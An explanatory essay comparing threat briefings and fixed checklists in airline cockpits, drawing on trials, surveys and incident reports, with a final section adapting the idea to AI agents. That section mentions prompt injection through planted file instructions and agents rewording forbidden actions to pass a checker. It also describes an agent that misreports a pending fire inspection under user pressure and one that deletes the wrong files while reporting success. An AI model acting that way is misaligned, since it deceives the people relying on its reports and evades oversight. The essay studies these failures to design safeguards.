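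The pilots who had briefed were off by an average of 0.3 degrees on heading, compared with 7.3 degrees for the others. They were also more accurate on fuel flow and voltage. With so many comparisons, the voltage result could easily be chance, but the other two are more convincing. The pilots who briefed were not reliably better on fuel remaining or time remaining, even though both were on their list. The trial shows that a repeated briefing can help pilots keep track of some of what their aircraft is doing now, but it did not test whether they could anticipate a threat.

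The table ranks these studies by how well their designs separate the effect of training or briefing from the skill of the crew.

| Design | Study | Sample | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Hoermann and colleagues | 16 airline crews | Observers' marks in a simulator | Awareness improved more with the course; threat management improved in both groups |
| Randomised trial | Winter and colleagues | 69 student pilots | Recall of ten instrument values | Better on three |
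| Comparison group | Potter | 40 helicopter pilots | Monitoring behaviour in a simulator | Better with the course |
| Before and after | Billman and colleagues | 38 airline pilots | Multiple-choice test | From 53.9% to 80.0% |
| Before and after | Tuccio | 21 pairs of novices | Experts' ratings of briefings | Higher afterwards |
| Correlation | Spiker and colleagues | 11 military crews | Ratings of preparation and mission | .78 |
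| Correlation | Merritt and Klinect | Audited airline flights | Mismanaged threats | Fewer among crews who discussed strategies |

### What pilots say they brief

Many airline pilots say they already adapt their briefings to the flight. Billman and Hobbs (2024) surveyed 64 pilots for *The contribution of pilots to resilience in normal operations*, and 94% reported going beyond the required preflight briefing. The most common additions were fuel planning (45%), weather en route (42%) and further review of procedures such as those for engine failure (41%). Only 19% reported saying more than usual about how they planned to use the automation.

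Before the descent, 53.1% of the 64 pilots discussed a possible runway change in more detail than the procedures required. This was a sensible subject to choose, given how much trouble late changes caused in the LOSA Archive. The other 47% may still have mentioned a runway change without the extra detail. Because the sample is small, the figure has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way.

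The wording of the preflight question probably raised the 94%. Pilots first read that crews sometimes add information, then ticked which of a dozen topics they had discussed "in greater detail than usual". Since nearly all of them ticked something, the extra detail is probably routine. Billman and Hobbs leave open whether the result is a strength or a weakness. Pilots may be adapting well, or the required briefing may leave out things they need.

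Pilots' own reports show what they consider worth discussing. One pilot, asked whether anything had been particularly helpful, wrote, "Fatigue and there are multiple runways in the same direction." Another had discussed the two runways that controllers might assign and prepared landing data for both. But pilots may remember a briefing as better than it was, and they can't know whether the flight would have gone differently without it.

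### When something else happens

A briefing tells pilots what to expect, which strongly affects what they notice. *Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions* (2009) combines 35 studies of rare events, such as another aircraft straying onto the runway, in realistic flight simulations. Pilots missed these events much less often when they had reason to expect them.

Expectation also affects how well pilots respond. In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017), 20 pilots recovered twice from the same simulated stall, in which the wings lose lift. On one flight, the researchers told them the stall would come as they crossed a landmark. On the other, the researchers led them to expect a test of disorientation and had them rate their motion sickness on a scale beside the throttles just as the stall began. The pilots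 had significantly more difficulty following the recovery procedure when the stall surprised them.

All 20 pilots had gone over that procedure in a 20-minute briefing and practised stalls in the simulator shortly before. Pilots can therefore review a manoeuvre and still perform it worse when surprised. A crew that reviews the wind-shear escape before descending may still respond badly if they have stopped thinking about wind shear by the time they meet it. The review is probably still worthwhile, since Landman and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which pilots struggled to recover from a stall without a recent refresher. Agreeing on a cue may also help, because it gives the pilots something to watch for after the briefing.

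Naming one threat could also make pilots slower to notice another. The stall experiment hints at this, since the pilots were thinking about disorientation when the stall began. But the experiment can't separate the harm of a wrong expectation from the benefit of a right one, or from the distraction of the rating scale. A third flight, with neither a warning nor a false lead, would have helped to separate these effects.

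Pilots who have settled on an explanation may also look mainly for evidence that supports it. This tendency, called confirmation bias, was the most common bias in *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (2025), a study of false satellite navigation signals. All the participants seemed to assume at first that an instrument had failed. Experienced pilots were more likely to use the radio when unsure, but they were not immune to the bias. A briefed threat could likewise supply a wrong explanation. For example, a crew that has just discussed gusts might blame them for a falling airspeed when the real cause is too little thrust.

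Even a small loss of attention to ordinary monitoring could outweigh the benefit of briefing threats. In the LOSA Archive, 777 undesired aircraft states began with a mismanaged threat and about 1,800 began with a spontaneous error. If briefings had prevented a fifth of the first group, there would have been about 155 fewer undesired states. If they had also distracted crews enough to increase the second group by a tenth, that would have added about 180. There is no evidence that briefings do this much harm, but a study limited to the threats crews had briefed would miss it.

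### Threats that pilots keep to themselves

If one pilot notices a threat and decides not to mention it, the crew can't agree on a countermeasure. Perkins, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *The Persistence of Safety Silence*, found that most pilots, when flying as first officers, had hesitated to share safety information or had received a response that silenced them. Two-thirds of the 822 pilots surveyed said they hesitated between one and ten times a year. Many described captains who micromanaged them or made demeaning remarks.

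Bienefeld and Grote (2012), in *Silence that may kill*, asked 1,751 crew members about occasions when they could have spoken up. They had stayed silent on half of them, mainly because they feared damaging a relationship or being punished, or because of operational pressure. These figures rely on memory, and people may forget times when they spoke up and nothing came of it, so the true share of silence could be lower. Still, two large surveys make the problem hard to dismiss.

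T-P-C could reduce some of this silence, because the pilot flying asks for the threats and the pilot monitoring has to answer. Perkins and colleagues found that first officers felt safer speaking up when captains invited feedback and admitted that they could be wrong. A captain who asks sincerely invites feedback on every flight, but one who asks only because the procedure requires it may be told only about the weather.

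A first officer may not voice concerns about the captain's own flying even when asked sincerely, because the reasons to keep quiet are the same under T-P-C as under the old briefing. These are often the concerns that matter, since most undesired states in the archive began with the crew's own errors.

In *Optimizing Risk Mitigation with Advanced Interpersonal Skills Training*, Perkins (2024) used data from 1,600 pilots at a leading US airline to study a lecture course on interpersonal skills. Pilots valued these skills more highly after the course, but it is much easier to agree in a survey that candour is important than to be candid with a captain one has just met.

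### A trial of T-P-C

A convincing trial would randomly assign crews from one airline to T-P-C or to the standard briefing. Both groups would need the same amount of training, because extra attention from instructors could otherwise explain a difference. A third group could use a standard briefing cut to the length of T-P-C. If this group did as well as the T-P-C group, the benefit would come from dropping unnecessary items, not from putting threats first.

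Each crew would fly several arrivals in a simulator. One would include a threat pilots could find in their paperwork, such as forecast wind shear. Another would include an event that no crew could reasonably brief, to test whether discussing particular threats makes pilots less attentive to everything else. On a third, the researchers would enter the wrong runway in the flight computer and see whether the crew noticed.

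The raters would watch only what happened after the briefing, without knowing which kind the crew had given. Someone else would have to record the briefings, because pilots who add threats to a standard briefing could brief much like the T-P-C group.

Showing an effect on ordinary flights would take a much larger trial. If T-P-C prevented half of the undesired aircraft states that begin with a mismanaged threat, the share of flights that enter any undesired state might fall from about 33%, the rate in the LOSA Archive, to 28%. An airline would need to observe roughly 1,300 flights in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that change, many times more than the U.S. Air Force observes in one audit.

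Using aircraft recorders would be cheaper because they cover every flight. An airline could introduce T-P-C at its bases in random order and compare the rates of unstable approaches at bases that had and had not switched. Detecting a fall from 5% of flights to 4% would take about 6,700 flights in each group, or somewhat more because crews at the same base tend to fly alike. A large airline flies that many in a week or two. Alaska Airlines could not make this comparison because it introduced the format on a single date, but an airline still planning its rollout could do so at little extra cost.

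## Specific briefings and fixed checklists compared

An airline has to decide which hazards to put on a checklist and which to leave to a briefing, usually without running a trial first. The choice depends largely on the kind of mistake the airline wants to prevent.

### Forgetting and surprise

A checklist has the same items whatever the situation, and it helps the crew remember steps they already know, such as setting the flaps for take-off. In a threat briefing, the crew chooses the items to suit the situation, so that they are less likely to be surprised. Pilots who meet wind shear unprepared, for example, may not have forgotten anything. They may have heard the warning in the airport's broadcast and never asked themselves what they would do about it.

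Under the US rule on cockpit checks, the purpose of a checklist is to ensure that a pilot does not have to "rely upon his memory for items to be checked" (quoted in Degani and Wiener, 1990, *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*). Gross adds, in an article published by the Flight Safety Foundation, that a written list keeps every item put on it. But the list cannot supply an item that was left off it.

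Experienced pilots need checklists too. Nowinski, Holbrook and Dismukes randomly sampled 1,299 voluntary incident reports from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System and found that 75 (about 6%) described pilots' memory failures. They attribute these lapses to the way normal memory handles routine, well-learned tasks, not to a lack of expertise. The 6% doesn't measure how often pilots forget things, because pilots can't report lapses they never discover.

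| | Fixed checklist | Threat briefing |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | What its writers foresaw, on every flight | What the crew notices today, including hazards on no list |
| Dependence on expertise | Low for choosing the items, higher for recognising a wrong setting | High throughout |
| Time | Similar on every flight, and longer with each added item | From a few seconds to several minutes |
| Ease of audit | Easy, because an observer can follow the card | Hard, because an observer has to know what the crew should have noticed |
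| Typical failure | A pilot gives the right answer without looking | The pilots name the obvious threats and miss the important one |

Fixed checklists are much easier to audit than threat briefings, which matters more to an airline than to its pilots. Degani and Wiener list quality control among the purposes of a checklist, since managers and regulators use it to supervise how crews set up the aircraft. Merritt and Klinect count a missed briefing item as an error, but crews cannot make that error in a briefing with no required items. An audit after Alaska Airlines' change could therefore show fewer omissions even if crews were no better prepared.

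An auditor could instead read the flight's paperwork beforehand, list the threats a careful crew would find, and compare the list with what the pilots say. But this takes an expert and a lot of time, and two experts might list different threats.

### How pilots get a checklist wrong

Degani and Wiener observed 42 crews on 72 flights at one US airline and interviewed 15 pilots from seven airlines. Some pilots answered as soon as they heard an item, without looking at the switch. Others called out several items at once and got the answers back together. One flight engineer ran the whole checklist from memory for an entire trip. Nearly all the pilots interviewed said checklists often became an automatic routine, which some called "sing-song".

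A crew can give the correct reply to a checklist item even when the aircraft is not configured correctly. In 1988, a Delta Boeing 727 crashed at Dallas-Fort Worth after its crew tried to take off without extending the flaps. The cockpit recording includes the correct reply to the flap item, less than a second after the question. The NTSB describes a similar failure before a crash in Madrid, where the first officer called out the proper flap setting instead of the one indicated.

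Dismukes and Berman (2008), in *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations*, counted 27 major US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that investigators attributed mainly to crew error. In five of them, the crew forgot a critical task and did not catch the omission with the checklist. These figures can't show how often a checklist works, because they leave out flights where the crew caught an omission, such as flaps left up, and avoided an accident.

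For *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010), Berman watched 60 ordinary flights at three airlines and recorded 194 departures from checklist procedure, or 3.2 per flight. In nearly half of these, pilots either answered without looking or set each switch as they read the item instead of beforehand. Setting switches while reading saves time but removes the second check.

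Most checklist use was correct. One of the airlines had ten checklists with 197 spoken items and replies in total, and Dismukes and Berman estimate that pilots deviated on well under 1% of their opportunities to do so. But crews caught only 14% of the checklist deviations. Berman was the only observer, so the counts depend on his judgment.

The same flights included 57 cases of poor planning for contingencies, almost one per flight. A good briefing might prevent some of these, but a normal checklist does little, because its writers can't know which contingency will matter on a given flight.

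The chance of missing an item also rises as a list grows. Degani and Wiener cite an estimate by Swain and Guttman, from work on nuclear power plants, that operators omit about one item in 100 when a list has no way to tick items off, and about three in 1,000 when it does. If omissions are independent, a crew with a 50-item list has about a 40% chance of missing at least one item without ticking and about a 14% chance with ticking. The FAA adds that other people have more time to interrupt a longer checklist.

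### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the comparison depends on what crews notice and remember.

Suppose one hazard is present on every flight and causes an expected loss of 1.0 if the crew does nothing about it. Twenty other hazards depend on the situation. Each is present on 5% of flights and causes a loss of 2 when present, so its expected loss is 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 per flight. Together, the twenty add 2.0, for a total expected loss of 3.0 per flight.

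A five-item checklist covers the constant hazard and four of the others. It averts 1.0 + (4 × 0.1) = 1.4.

A crew that uses only a briefing spots 80% of the situational hazards present and remembers the constant hazard 70% of the time, so it averts (0.8 × 2.0) + (0.7 × 1.0) = 2.3.

If the crew uses both, the checklist prevents 1.4 of the expected loss and leaves sixteen situational hazards with a combined expected loss of 1.6. The briefing prevents 80% of that, or 1.28, so together they prevent 2.68.

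| Method | Constant hazard | Situational hazards | Total averted, out of 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-item checklist | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Briefing | 0.7 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| One-item checklist and briefing | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Five-item checklist and briefing | 1.0 | 1.68 | 2.68 |

The four situational items are worth 0.4 to a crew that doesn't brief but only 0.08 to one that does, because a crew that briefs would have spotted most of those hazards anyway. The item for the constant hazard is worth 0.3 even to a crew that briefs.

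The briefing's advantage depends on the share *s* of the situational hazards present that the crew spots. The briefing averts 0.7 + 2*s* and the checklist averts 1.4, so the checklist does better when the crew spots fewer than 35% of these hazards.

That threshold rises if pilots leave constant hazards out of the briefing, as some advise. In *Threat Mitigation for Briefings* (SUGDM, 2024), a trainee on a pilots' forum asked how to find suitable threats for a departure in poor visibility with one runway in use. One person replied that terrain at Kathmandu is a threat on every flight and so isn't worth mentioning. In the example, a crew that followed this advice and had no checklist would need to spot 70% of the situational hazards to match the list. The advice is reasonable only if a checklist or another procedure deals with the constant hazard.

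### What changes if the assumptions fail

The example assumes that the crew averts every hazard it catches. In practice, pilots may name a threat but choose a poor countermeasure, or forget it half an hour later. A checklist item usually has a tested remedy, such as moving the flap lever. If checklist remedies always worked and briefing countermeasures worked only 61% of the time, the two methods would avert the same amount.

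It also assumes pilots perform the checklist perfectly. Suppose they properly check the constant hazard on only 90% of flights. The checklist alone then leaves an expected loss of 0.1 from that hazard. Adding a briefing that catches it 70% of the time would cut the loss to 0.03 if the checklist and the briefing fail independently. They may not, because a tired or hurried crew is more likely to do both badly.

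Limited attention affects both tools. In the example, about a quarter of flights have two or more situational hazards. If the crew could deal with only one of the hazards it spotted, the briefing would avert about 1.8 instead of 2.3. That is still more than the checklist's 1.4, but the advantage would shrink from about 0.9 to 0.4.

If attention were unlimited, the best checklist would contain all 21 hazards and avert the full 3.0, and pilots would not need to brief. But only two of those items would apply on an average flight, and pilots who keep answering irrelevant questions may start answering without looking. Suppose each item on the list reduces the chance of checking any given item properly by three percentage points. The best list would then have 12 items and avert about 1.34, while the full list would avert only 1.11. The three-point figure is invented, like the others, but the example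 shows how an airline can make a checklist worse by adding sensible items.

The example also leaves out hazards that nobody has thought of before. No checklist can contain these, but a briefing might reveal them, so including them would favour the briefing.

### The case for judgment

Loudon and Moriarty want to free pilots from the required list of briefing items. Part of their case draws on the book *Drive*, in which Daniel Pink argues that autonomy, mastery and purpose motivate people to work better than rewards and punishments do. They think a rule that pilots must brief certain items "or else" gives pilots the wrong reason to brief, and that pilots should use their professional skill to analyse the risk and decide what needs discussion. Stuart Lau similarly writes in AIN that adjusting a briefing to the flight requires "a high level of autonomy".

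This argument works well for crews who notice most of what matters. One pilot who replied to the trainee on the forum had just landed a Boeing 737 Max with one thrust reverser out of use. The crew had allowed for the longer stopping distance an hour earlier, when they set the landing speed and the brakes. The briefing therefore covered only what would be different on the runway: the pilot would leave one reverser alone, its indication would not appear, and they would take a later exit. A required list would have made the briefing longer without improving safety much.

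But although autonomy gives pilots a reason to look for threats, it doesn't give them the knowledge to find them. It also doesn't correct the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge an event more likely when examples come easily to mind. A crew that flew through a thunderstorm yesterday will probably mention thunderstorms today, and may not think about a change to the taxi route.

Suppose that pilots in the invented example always spot the same sixteen situational hazards and always miss the same four. The two tools together avert the full 3.0 if the checklist contains the four hazards they miss, but only 2.6 if it contains four they always spot. An airline should therefore choose some checklist items by what its crews tend to overlook, not only by how serious each hazard is. It can learn what they overlook from cockpit audits and pilots' reports.

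Novices are likely to miss more than experienced pilots. The trainee on the forum could describe the low visibility and the single runway but didn't know what to do about either. Experienced pilots replied with suggestions such as carrying extra fuel for taxi delays and having another airport to land at if the weather prevented a return. One also said it was fine to answer "no threats", which is poor advice for a beginner because flights without threats are rare.

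Dismukes and Berman found that pilots in their first year in an aircraft type and seat made no more deviations than other pilots. This is weak evidence about novices, because all three airlines hired only pilots with substantial experience, and Dismukes and Berman warn that the result may not apply to smaller airlines. The deviations they counted were departures from procedure, and a pilot can follow every procedure and still miss a threat.

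Pilots who are allowed to shorten a briefing may skip it altogether. Alaska's pilots left items out of the old briefing, perhaps because the list was bad, but this also shows that pilots will drop a required safety step when they think it is irrelevant. If they are sometimes wrong, a rule that lets them decide will make their errors harder to see.

### When pilots recite the threats

Perkins and Wells concede in AeroSafety World that some pilots may recite the examples on their cards mechanically and that others may ignore the process altogether. They give no figures for either group.

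Reading out "weather, terrain, traffic" would avert nothing in the invented example. It in effect turns the card into a bad checklist. When one pilot answers "flaps five", the other can confirm it by looking at the lever, but neither can confirm "terrain" that way, and the word doesn't tell them what to do. The crew may also feel that it has dealt with the question and stop looking for the threat particular to the flight.

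Lau asks pilots to keep the briefing fresh and warns against "another canned briefing". This is sensible, but it depends on motivation that a crew reciting its briefing already lacks. Perkins and Wells prefer to change the system around the pilots, which is one reason they propose an automated threat score. Pilots would have to acknowledge a coloured light, and this could become mechanical too, though the light would at least change from flight to flight.

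Removing the examples from the card would stop pilots from reciting them but would also take away help that novices need. An airline could instead ask pilots to name their own threats first and then consult the card, so that the card only adds to their list. It could also require a countermeasure for each threat, as Alaska's T-P-C briefing does. Pilots can easily recite "terrain", but it is harder for them to say what they will do about it without thinking about a particular hill.

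### Why Alaska kept both

Alaska Airlines pilots still run normal checklists rather than relying on judgment alone, and their silent set-up covers the same kinds of items every time. The airline could not have dropped all its checklists, because US rules require an approved cockpit check before engine start, take-off and landing.

One incident in Degani and Wiener shows why a crew needs both a specific briefing and a fixed checklist, and why the two have to connect. On a 95°F day, a crew worked out that their heavy aircraft could take off only with the flaps at 5, instead of the usual 1. Both pilots acknowledged this, but they then set the speeds for flaps 1, moved the flaps to 1, and confirmed flaps 1 on the take-off checklist. Halfway through the take-off run, one of them noticed and moved the lever to 5.

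The crew had anticipated the problem and the checklist contained the right item, but the pilots acted out of habit, so neither defence worked. They needed to link what was unusual about the flight to the moment when they would act on it. For example, they could have agreed that when the checklist reached the flaps, the pilot monitoring would read the setting from the take-off calculation instead of answering from memory. A briefing can prepare pilots to take a particular checklist item seriously, and the checklist can then remind them of the threat at the right time.

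Some fixed lists also apply only in certain situations, such as the emergency checklist for an engine fire. The crew uses one when a warning light comes on or when they judge it necessary, but its items don't depend on what the pilots remember. Such lists work well for hazards that are rare but well understood.

### Data that load themselves

Alaska's most questionable decision was to drop the spoken cross-check of data that load automatically, such as the waypoints of a departure or arrival. Loudon and Moriarty say the spoken check may have been important when the systems were new, but the systems have improved over the years and proved reliable. Pilots still check these data silently during the set-up. The FAA wants one pilot to program the computer and another to confirm the entries independently, and a silent check can meet that standard if both pilots actually do it.

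On Berman's 60 flights, however, pilots omitted 113 required verifications, and crews caught one of them. The flap accidents show that a spoken check doesn't prove anyone looked, but the other pilot has even less to notice when nothing is said.

Reliability in normal use is also a poor guide to what happens after a change. Controllers can now send a new route as a text message, which the crew loads into the flight computer. After loading a partial reroute sent this way, pilots have to re-enter the departure procedure by hand. The FAA's *Recommended Procedures for Controller Pilot Data Link Communications and Partial Re-route Clearances* describes 20 deviations in 2022 at Teterboro, near New York, in which aircraft flew directly into Newark's arrival corridor.

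A reader commenting on OPSGROUP's account of the problem says that in one system the new route also removes the cruise altitude, the departure runway and the take-off speeds. Pilots who checked all of these during set-up can lose them by pressing one button. The reader also complains that there is no specific checklist for restoring them, so the only safe course is to repeat the whole set-up. A short fixed checklist, used after any reroute, would probably help more here than a general discussion of threats.

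The problem continues on oceanic flights. The FAA's *Failure to Promptly/Correctly Load Controller-Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC) Route Uplinks* (January 2026) reports that controllers at Gander in Canada saw a significant increase in crews loading new routes late or incorrectly after oceanic clearance procedures changed in December 2024. Some pilots confirmed their assigned route before they finished loading it. Others mistook a new route to a point for permission to fly straight there. In such cases, the aircraft would go the wrong way even if the equipment worked perfectly.

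Checking the computer against the clearance can catch this kind of mistake. In a pilot's report reproduced by the Flight Safety Foundation, a first officer had selected the correct departure but the wrong branch of it. The other pilot did this check, saw that a waypoint was missing, and had it added.

The comparison is less useful when the name on the screen is right but the data behind it are wrong. NASA ASRS's *CENAMER CPDLC Load Concerns* (2026) relays a first officer's report of a reroute over Central America. The crew loaded a clearance direct to a point called LIB, and the aircraft continued in roughly the same direction. After a fuel warning prompted a closer look, they found that the computer had loaded a point nowhere near their destination. NASA has not verified the report. If it is accurate, two pilots reading "LIB" to each other would have agreed and both been wrong. They needed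 to check something other than the name, such as the distance or the fuel.

Comparing two independent figures may not catch an error if the crew finds a reason to accept the difference. In July 2020, a TUI Boeing 737 flew uneventfully from Birmingham, England, with a load sheet that understated its weight by 1,244 kg. The UK's accident investigators, the AAIB, reported that after an upgrade the airline's reservation system had treated women with the title "Miss" as children and given each a standard weight of 35 kg instead of 69 kg. According to *B738, Birmingham UK, 2020*, the pilots noticed that the load sheet and the flight plan differed by 1,606 kg, but from past experience they judged the difference plausible and used the load sheet.

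Dropping the spoken check is therefore easiest to defend when the data have not changed since both pilots checked them and the software has not changed recently. After a reroute, the pilots should read the new route to each other point by point against the clearance, and compare its distance and fuel with those of the old one. After a software upgrade, the airline should restore the spoken check until it has evidence that the new version is reliable. It should also set a limit on the difference between the load sheet and the flight plan, above which the crew must ask for an explanation even if the difference seems plausible.

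## How an AI agent could brief its own task

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by using software tools, for example to run commands on a server. Like a flight crew at the gate, it often has general procedures but no list of the hazards of its particular job. It could name those hazards and decide what to do about each before it starts work. Nobody appears to have published work applying TEM or cockpit audits to AI agents, so most of the ideas have to be adapted by analogy.

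### What others have borrowed

In the closest published work, *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025) took twelve well-known causes of human error and looked for a counterpart to each in AI agents. The counterpart to fatigue, for example, is a task that needs more information than the agent can process. They also propose an "envisioning" step, in which the agent considers what all its proposed actions would lead to, what happens if one fails, whether that would breach a policy, and what would reduce the risk. This is close to a threat briefing, but they report no trial of it.

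Other writers have borrowed from crew resource management. The consultant Stephan Schwab (2026), in *Crew Resource Management for AI Pairing*, says agents should repeat an instruction back before acting on it. In one of his examples, a developer asks for a change to the parts of a service that administrators use, and the agent reads back a change to the whole service. The developer can then correct the agent before it touches any code. *The AI Pilot in Command*, by an airline pilot, recommends that agents wait for acknowledgment before any destructive step. Both works are practitioners' advice rather than research.

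*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies three established hazard analysis methods to a scenario with a coding agent. Analysts use such methods to study a whole organisation's arrangements, but a briefing would cover one task just before the agent begins it.

### The terms translated

| Term | In the cockpit | For an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | A thunderstorm, a wrong load sheet | Stale data, a folder that other programs share, instructions planted in a web page |
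| Error | A wrong altitude entered in the autopilot | A command run on the wrong folder |
| Mismanaged threat | A gate agent interrupts a checklist and the crew never finishes it | An out-of-date summary leads the agent to approve something it shouldn't |
| Undesired state | An unstable approach | A database migration that has stopped halfway |
| Countermeasure | Agreeing when to go around | Moving files aside before deleting them |
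| Pilot monitoring | The second pilot | A second model, a checking program or a person |

A half-finished database migration resembles an undesired aircraft state because it is risky but recoverable. Some records are in the new database and others only in the old one, so programs may read incomplete data. The agent can go back as long as the old copy survives, but if it deletes that copy too early, it can't reverse the loss.

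At least one test of agents already separates threats from errors in much the same way. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) divides 300 computer tasks into those with dangers in the environment, such as scam emails, and those where the agent itself starts the harm while following instructions that look harmless. But the second group includes fraud and data theft, which go far beyond a pilot's slip.

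An agent may read a file containing instructions that someone planted to make it misbehave. The attacker can reword them when they fail, whereas a thunderstorm doesn't adapt to a flight crew's plan. A briefing can remind the agent to treat what it reads in a file as information rather than orders, but limiting what the agent can do is a safer defence.

A vague request is a threat under the narrow definition, since the agent did not cause it. If the agent guesses instead of asking, the guess is the agent's error.

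An agent's own limits, like a pilot's fatigue, are internal, so they count as threats only under a wider definition like CASA's. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), a test of language models on aircraft emergencies in a simulated cockpit, found mistakes that came from a mismatch between the models' general knowledge and the requirements of the particular aircraft. That weakness belongs in a briefing whether or not it is called a threat, because the agent can respond by reading the manual for the system it is working on.

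### Deleting old log files

Suppose a user tells an agent to delete all log files older than 90 days from a folder on a company's server. The folder holds 10,000 log files, which are running records that programs keep of what they do. *OSGuard* (2026) tests agents on similar hazards, including destructive deletion and changes to the wrong target, by adding them to ordinary computer tasks.

Before it deletes anything, the agent looks for what could go wrong with this particular job.

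| Threat | Check | What the agent finds | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another service may use the folder | Search other programs' settings for the folder's name | A billing report reads the past year's payment logs | Keep payment logs for a year |
| The file dates may be wrong | Compare each file's date with the last entry inside it | A migration three weeks ago gave 300 files the date 1 January 1970 and stamped the rest with the day of the copy | Use the date of the last entry |
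| Some files may be under legal hold, an order to preserve them for a court case | Compare the folder with the legal team's register | 400 of the old files are on hold | Exclude them and have the legal team confirm the list |
| Deletion may be permanent | Look for a backup and try to restore one file | The nightly backup skips this folder | Move the files aside first and delete them only after approval |

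Going by the last entry in each file, 6,000 files are older than 90 days. The billing report needs 1,100 of them and the legal hold covers 400, with 100 in both groups. The agent therefore excludes 1,400 files, which leaves 4,600 to delete. It then sets out a plan:

1. List: write down the 4,600 files with their true dates, and the 1,400 exclusions with the reason for each.
2. Trial run: run the command in a mode that reports what it would do without doing it. The count must be 4,600, with no excluded file among them.
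3. Quarantine: move the files to a folder that no other program reads, and leave them there for seven days. If a program needs one, it will fail while the file still exists.
4. Approval: show the user the count, the dates and the exclusions, and wait for an answer.
5. Delete: remove files only from the quarantine folder, then check what remains in both folders.

This plan may be wrong if the agent has misunderstood why the user wants the files removed. Quarantining them for a week in another folder on the same disk frees no space, so it won't help a user who needs room by tomorrow. Albright's advice to state the objective before the plan applies here. The agent could ask for the reason, and quarantine the files on another disk if the user needs space.

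The agent stops if the count changes, if an excluded file turns up in quarantine, if another program reports a missing file, or if a command fails partway. After a partial failure, it puts the moved files back before it looks for the cause, which is the order Merritt and Klinect recommend for pilots. An agent usually has more time than a pilot, because a folder stays as it is while the agent thinks. It has less time with a live database, because new records keep arriving.

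The agent needs a new briefing if the user changes the folder or the cut-off date, if another program starts using the files, or if a different agent takes over with only a summary of the work. The legal team might also add a hold during the seven-day wait, so the agent should read the register again immediately before deleting.

### The same task with a generic list

Suppose the agent instead uses a fixed list of three questions. Does it have permission? Is there a backup? Is it working in the right environment, the live server rather than a test copy?

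The answers are yes, no and yes. Because there is no backup, the agent stops and copies the folder elsewhere. It then deletes every file dated more than 90 days ago, which includes only the 300 files dated 1970. If 120 of these are actually recent and 15 of the others are under legal hold, the agent has deleted 135 files it should have kept and left 5,820 of the 6,000 old ones in place, but it reports that the job is done.

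| Hazard | Generic list | Briefing |
|---|---|---|
| Another service needs the files | Misses it | Catches it |
| Wrong file dates | Misses them | Catches them |
| Legal hold | Misses it, because the account can delete the files | Catches it |
| No way to undo the deletion | Catches it | Catches it |
| Wrong server | Checks for it on every task | Catches it only if the agent thinks of it |

The backup question was more useful than the table suggests. It identified none of the first three hazards, but it made the damage from all of them repairable if someone notices before the backup is gone. The environment question is also worth keeping, because an agent connected to the wrong server could prepare a careful briefing about the wrong folder. As in the cockpit, it makes sense to run the short list first and then brief what is particular to the task.

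### Where the agent differs from a crew

Two pilots have had different careers, so one may know a hazard that the other has never met, whereas two copies of a model have had the same training and may miss the same hazards. If an agent and a checker each miss 20% of hazards, only 4% get past both when their misses are independent, but 20% do when they miss exactly the same ones.

*LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that a checker built on the same model as the agent helped considerably, but many unsafe actions remained. Blind spots shared by the checker and the agent may explain only some of these, and the agent's persistence may explain others. Bellay and colleagues warn that an agent may correctly reject a forbidden action, then reword it until it seems acceptable. A checker that sees only the final wording could accept it too.

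A checker is more useful if it has different information from the first model. The second model could start from the user's original request and the folder instead of the first model's summary. For the legal hold, a short program that compares the deletion list with the register is better than either model, because it will catch every registered file. It can't catch a hold that nobody has registered, so the legal team has to confirm the list.

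The reasons for putting threats first in a briefing also change. Alaska Airlines did so partly because people tend to remember what they hear first. A language model can refer back to the whole briefing at every step, though it may still lose track of parts of it. Bellay and colleagues describe agents that forget earlier instructions, including safety instructions, when given too much text to process. Repeating the exclusions just before the deletion is probably a better remedy than mentioning them first. Loudon and Moriarty's more practical reason still holds, because an agent that has identified the threats can plan around them.

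An agent may also write a good briefing and then ignore it. Tang, Li and colleagues found that models from 2023 to early 2025 recognised nearly every danger described in the abstract but usually took the risky action during a task. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent example from a simulated building-permit office. A summary listed a building as having passed all its inspections. The agent opened the source records, which showed that the fire-safety inspection was still pending. After a simulated user pressed it to keep things moving, the agent reported that it had found no blocking discrepancy and closed the permit.

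That agent made the right check but had no rule for what to do with the result. Pilots can fail in a similar way, like the crew that agreed on flaps 5 and then set flaps 1. An agent's tools can enforce the countermeasure, which is harder to do in a cockpit. In the log example, the delete command could reject any file outside the quarantine folder and stay locked until the user approves. The agent's statement that it has done a check is weaker protection, so the user should see the check's output.

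The agent has a clear advantage over pilots in that it can look up most of what it needs during the briefing, while pilots can't find out at the gate whether the wind will shift. In the example, four searches replaced four suspicions with facts. Agents already do some of this. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions between developers and coding agents and found that the agents typically read and searched before they changed anything. But they rarely asked the user for clarification, and some facts can only be learned by asking a person.

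### What an audit of ordinary work would add

Tests show how an agent behaves in situations that their designers thought of, and incident reports describe cases that went badly enough for someone to complain. Neither shows how often agents meet a shared folder in ordinary work, or how often they check who else uses it. Airlines used cockpit audits to answer the equivalent questions.

Aviation-style assessment of AI has so far looked more like a line check. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), human assessors graded two agents under a regulated training framework, using three 30-minute runs for each. The aircraft stayed safely separated, but the assessors noted six occasions when an agent had failed to ensure separation. Human assessors can therefore find errors in an agent's work even when the outcome is good, which an audit would also have to do.

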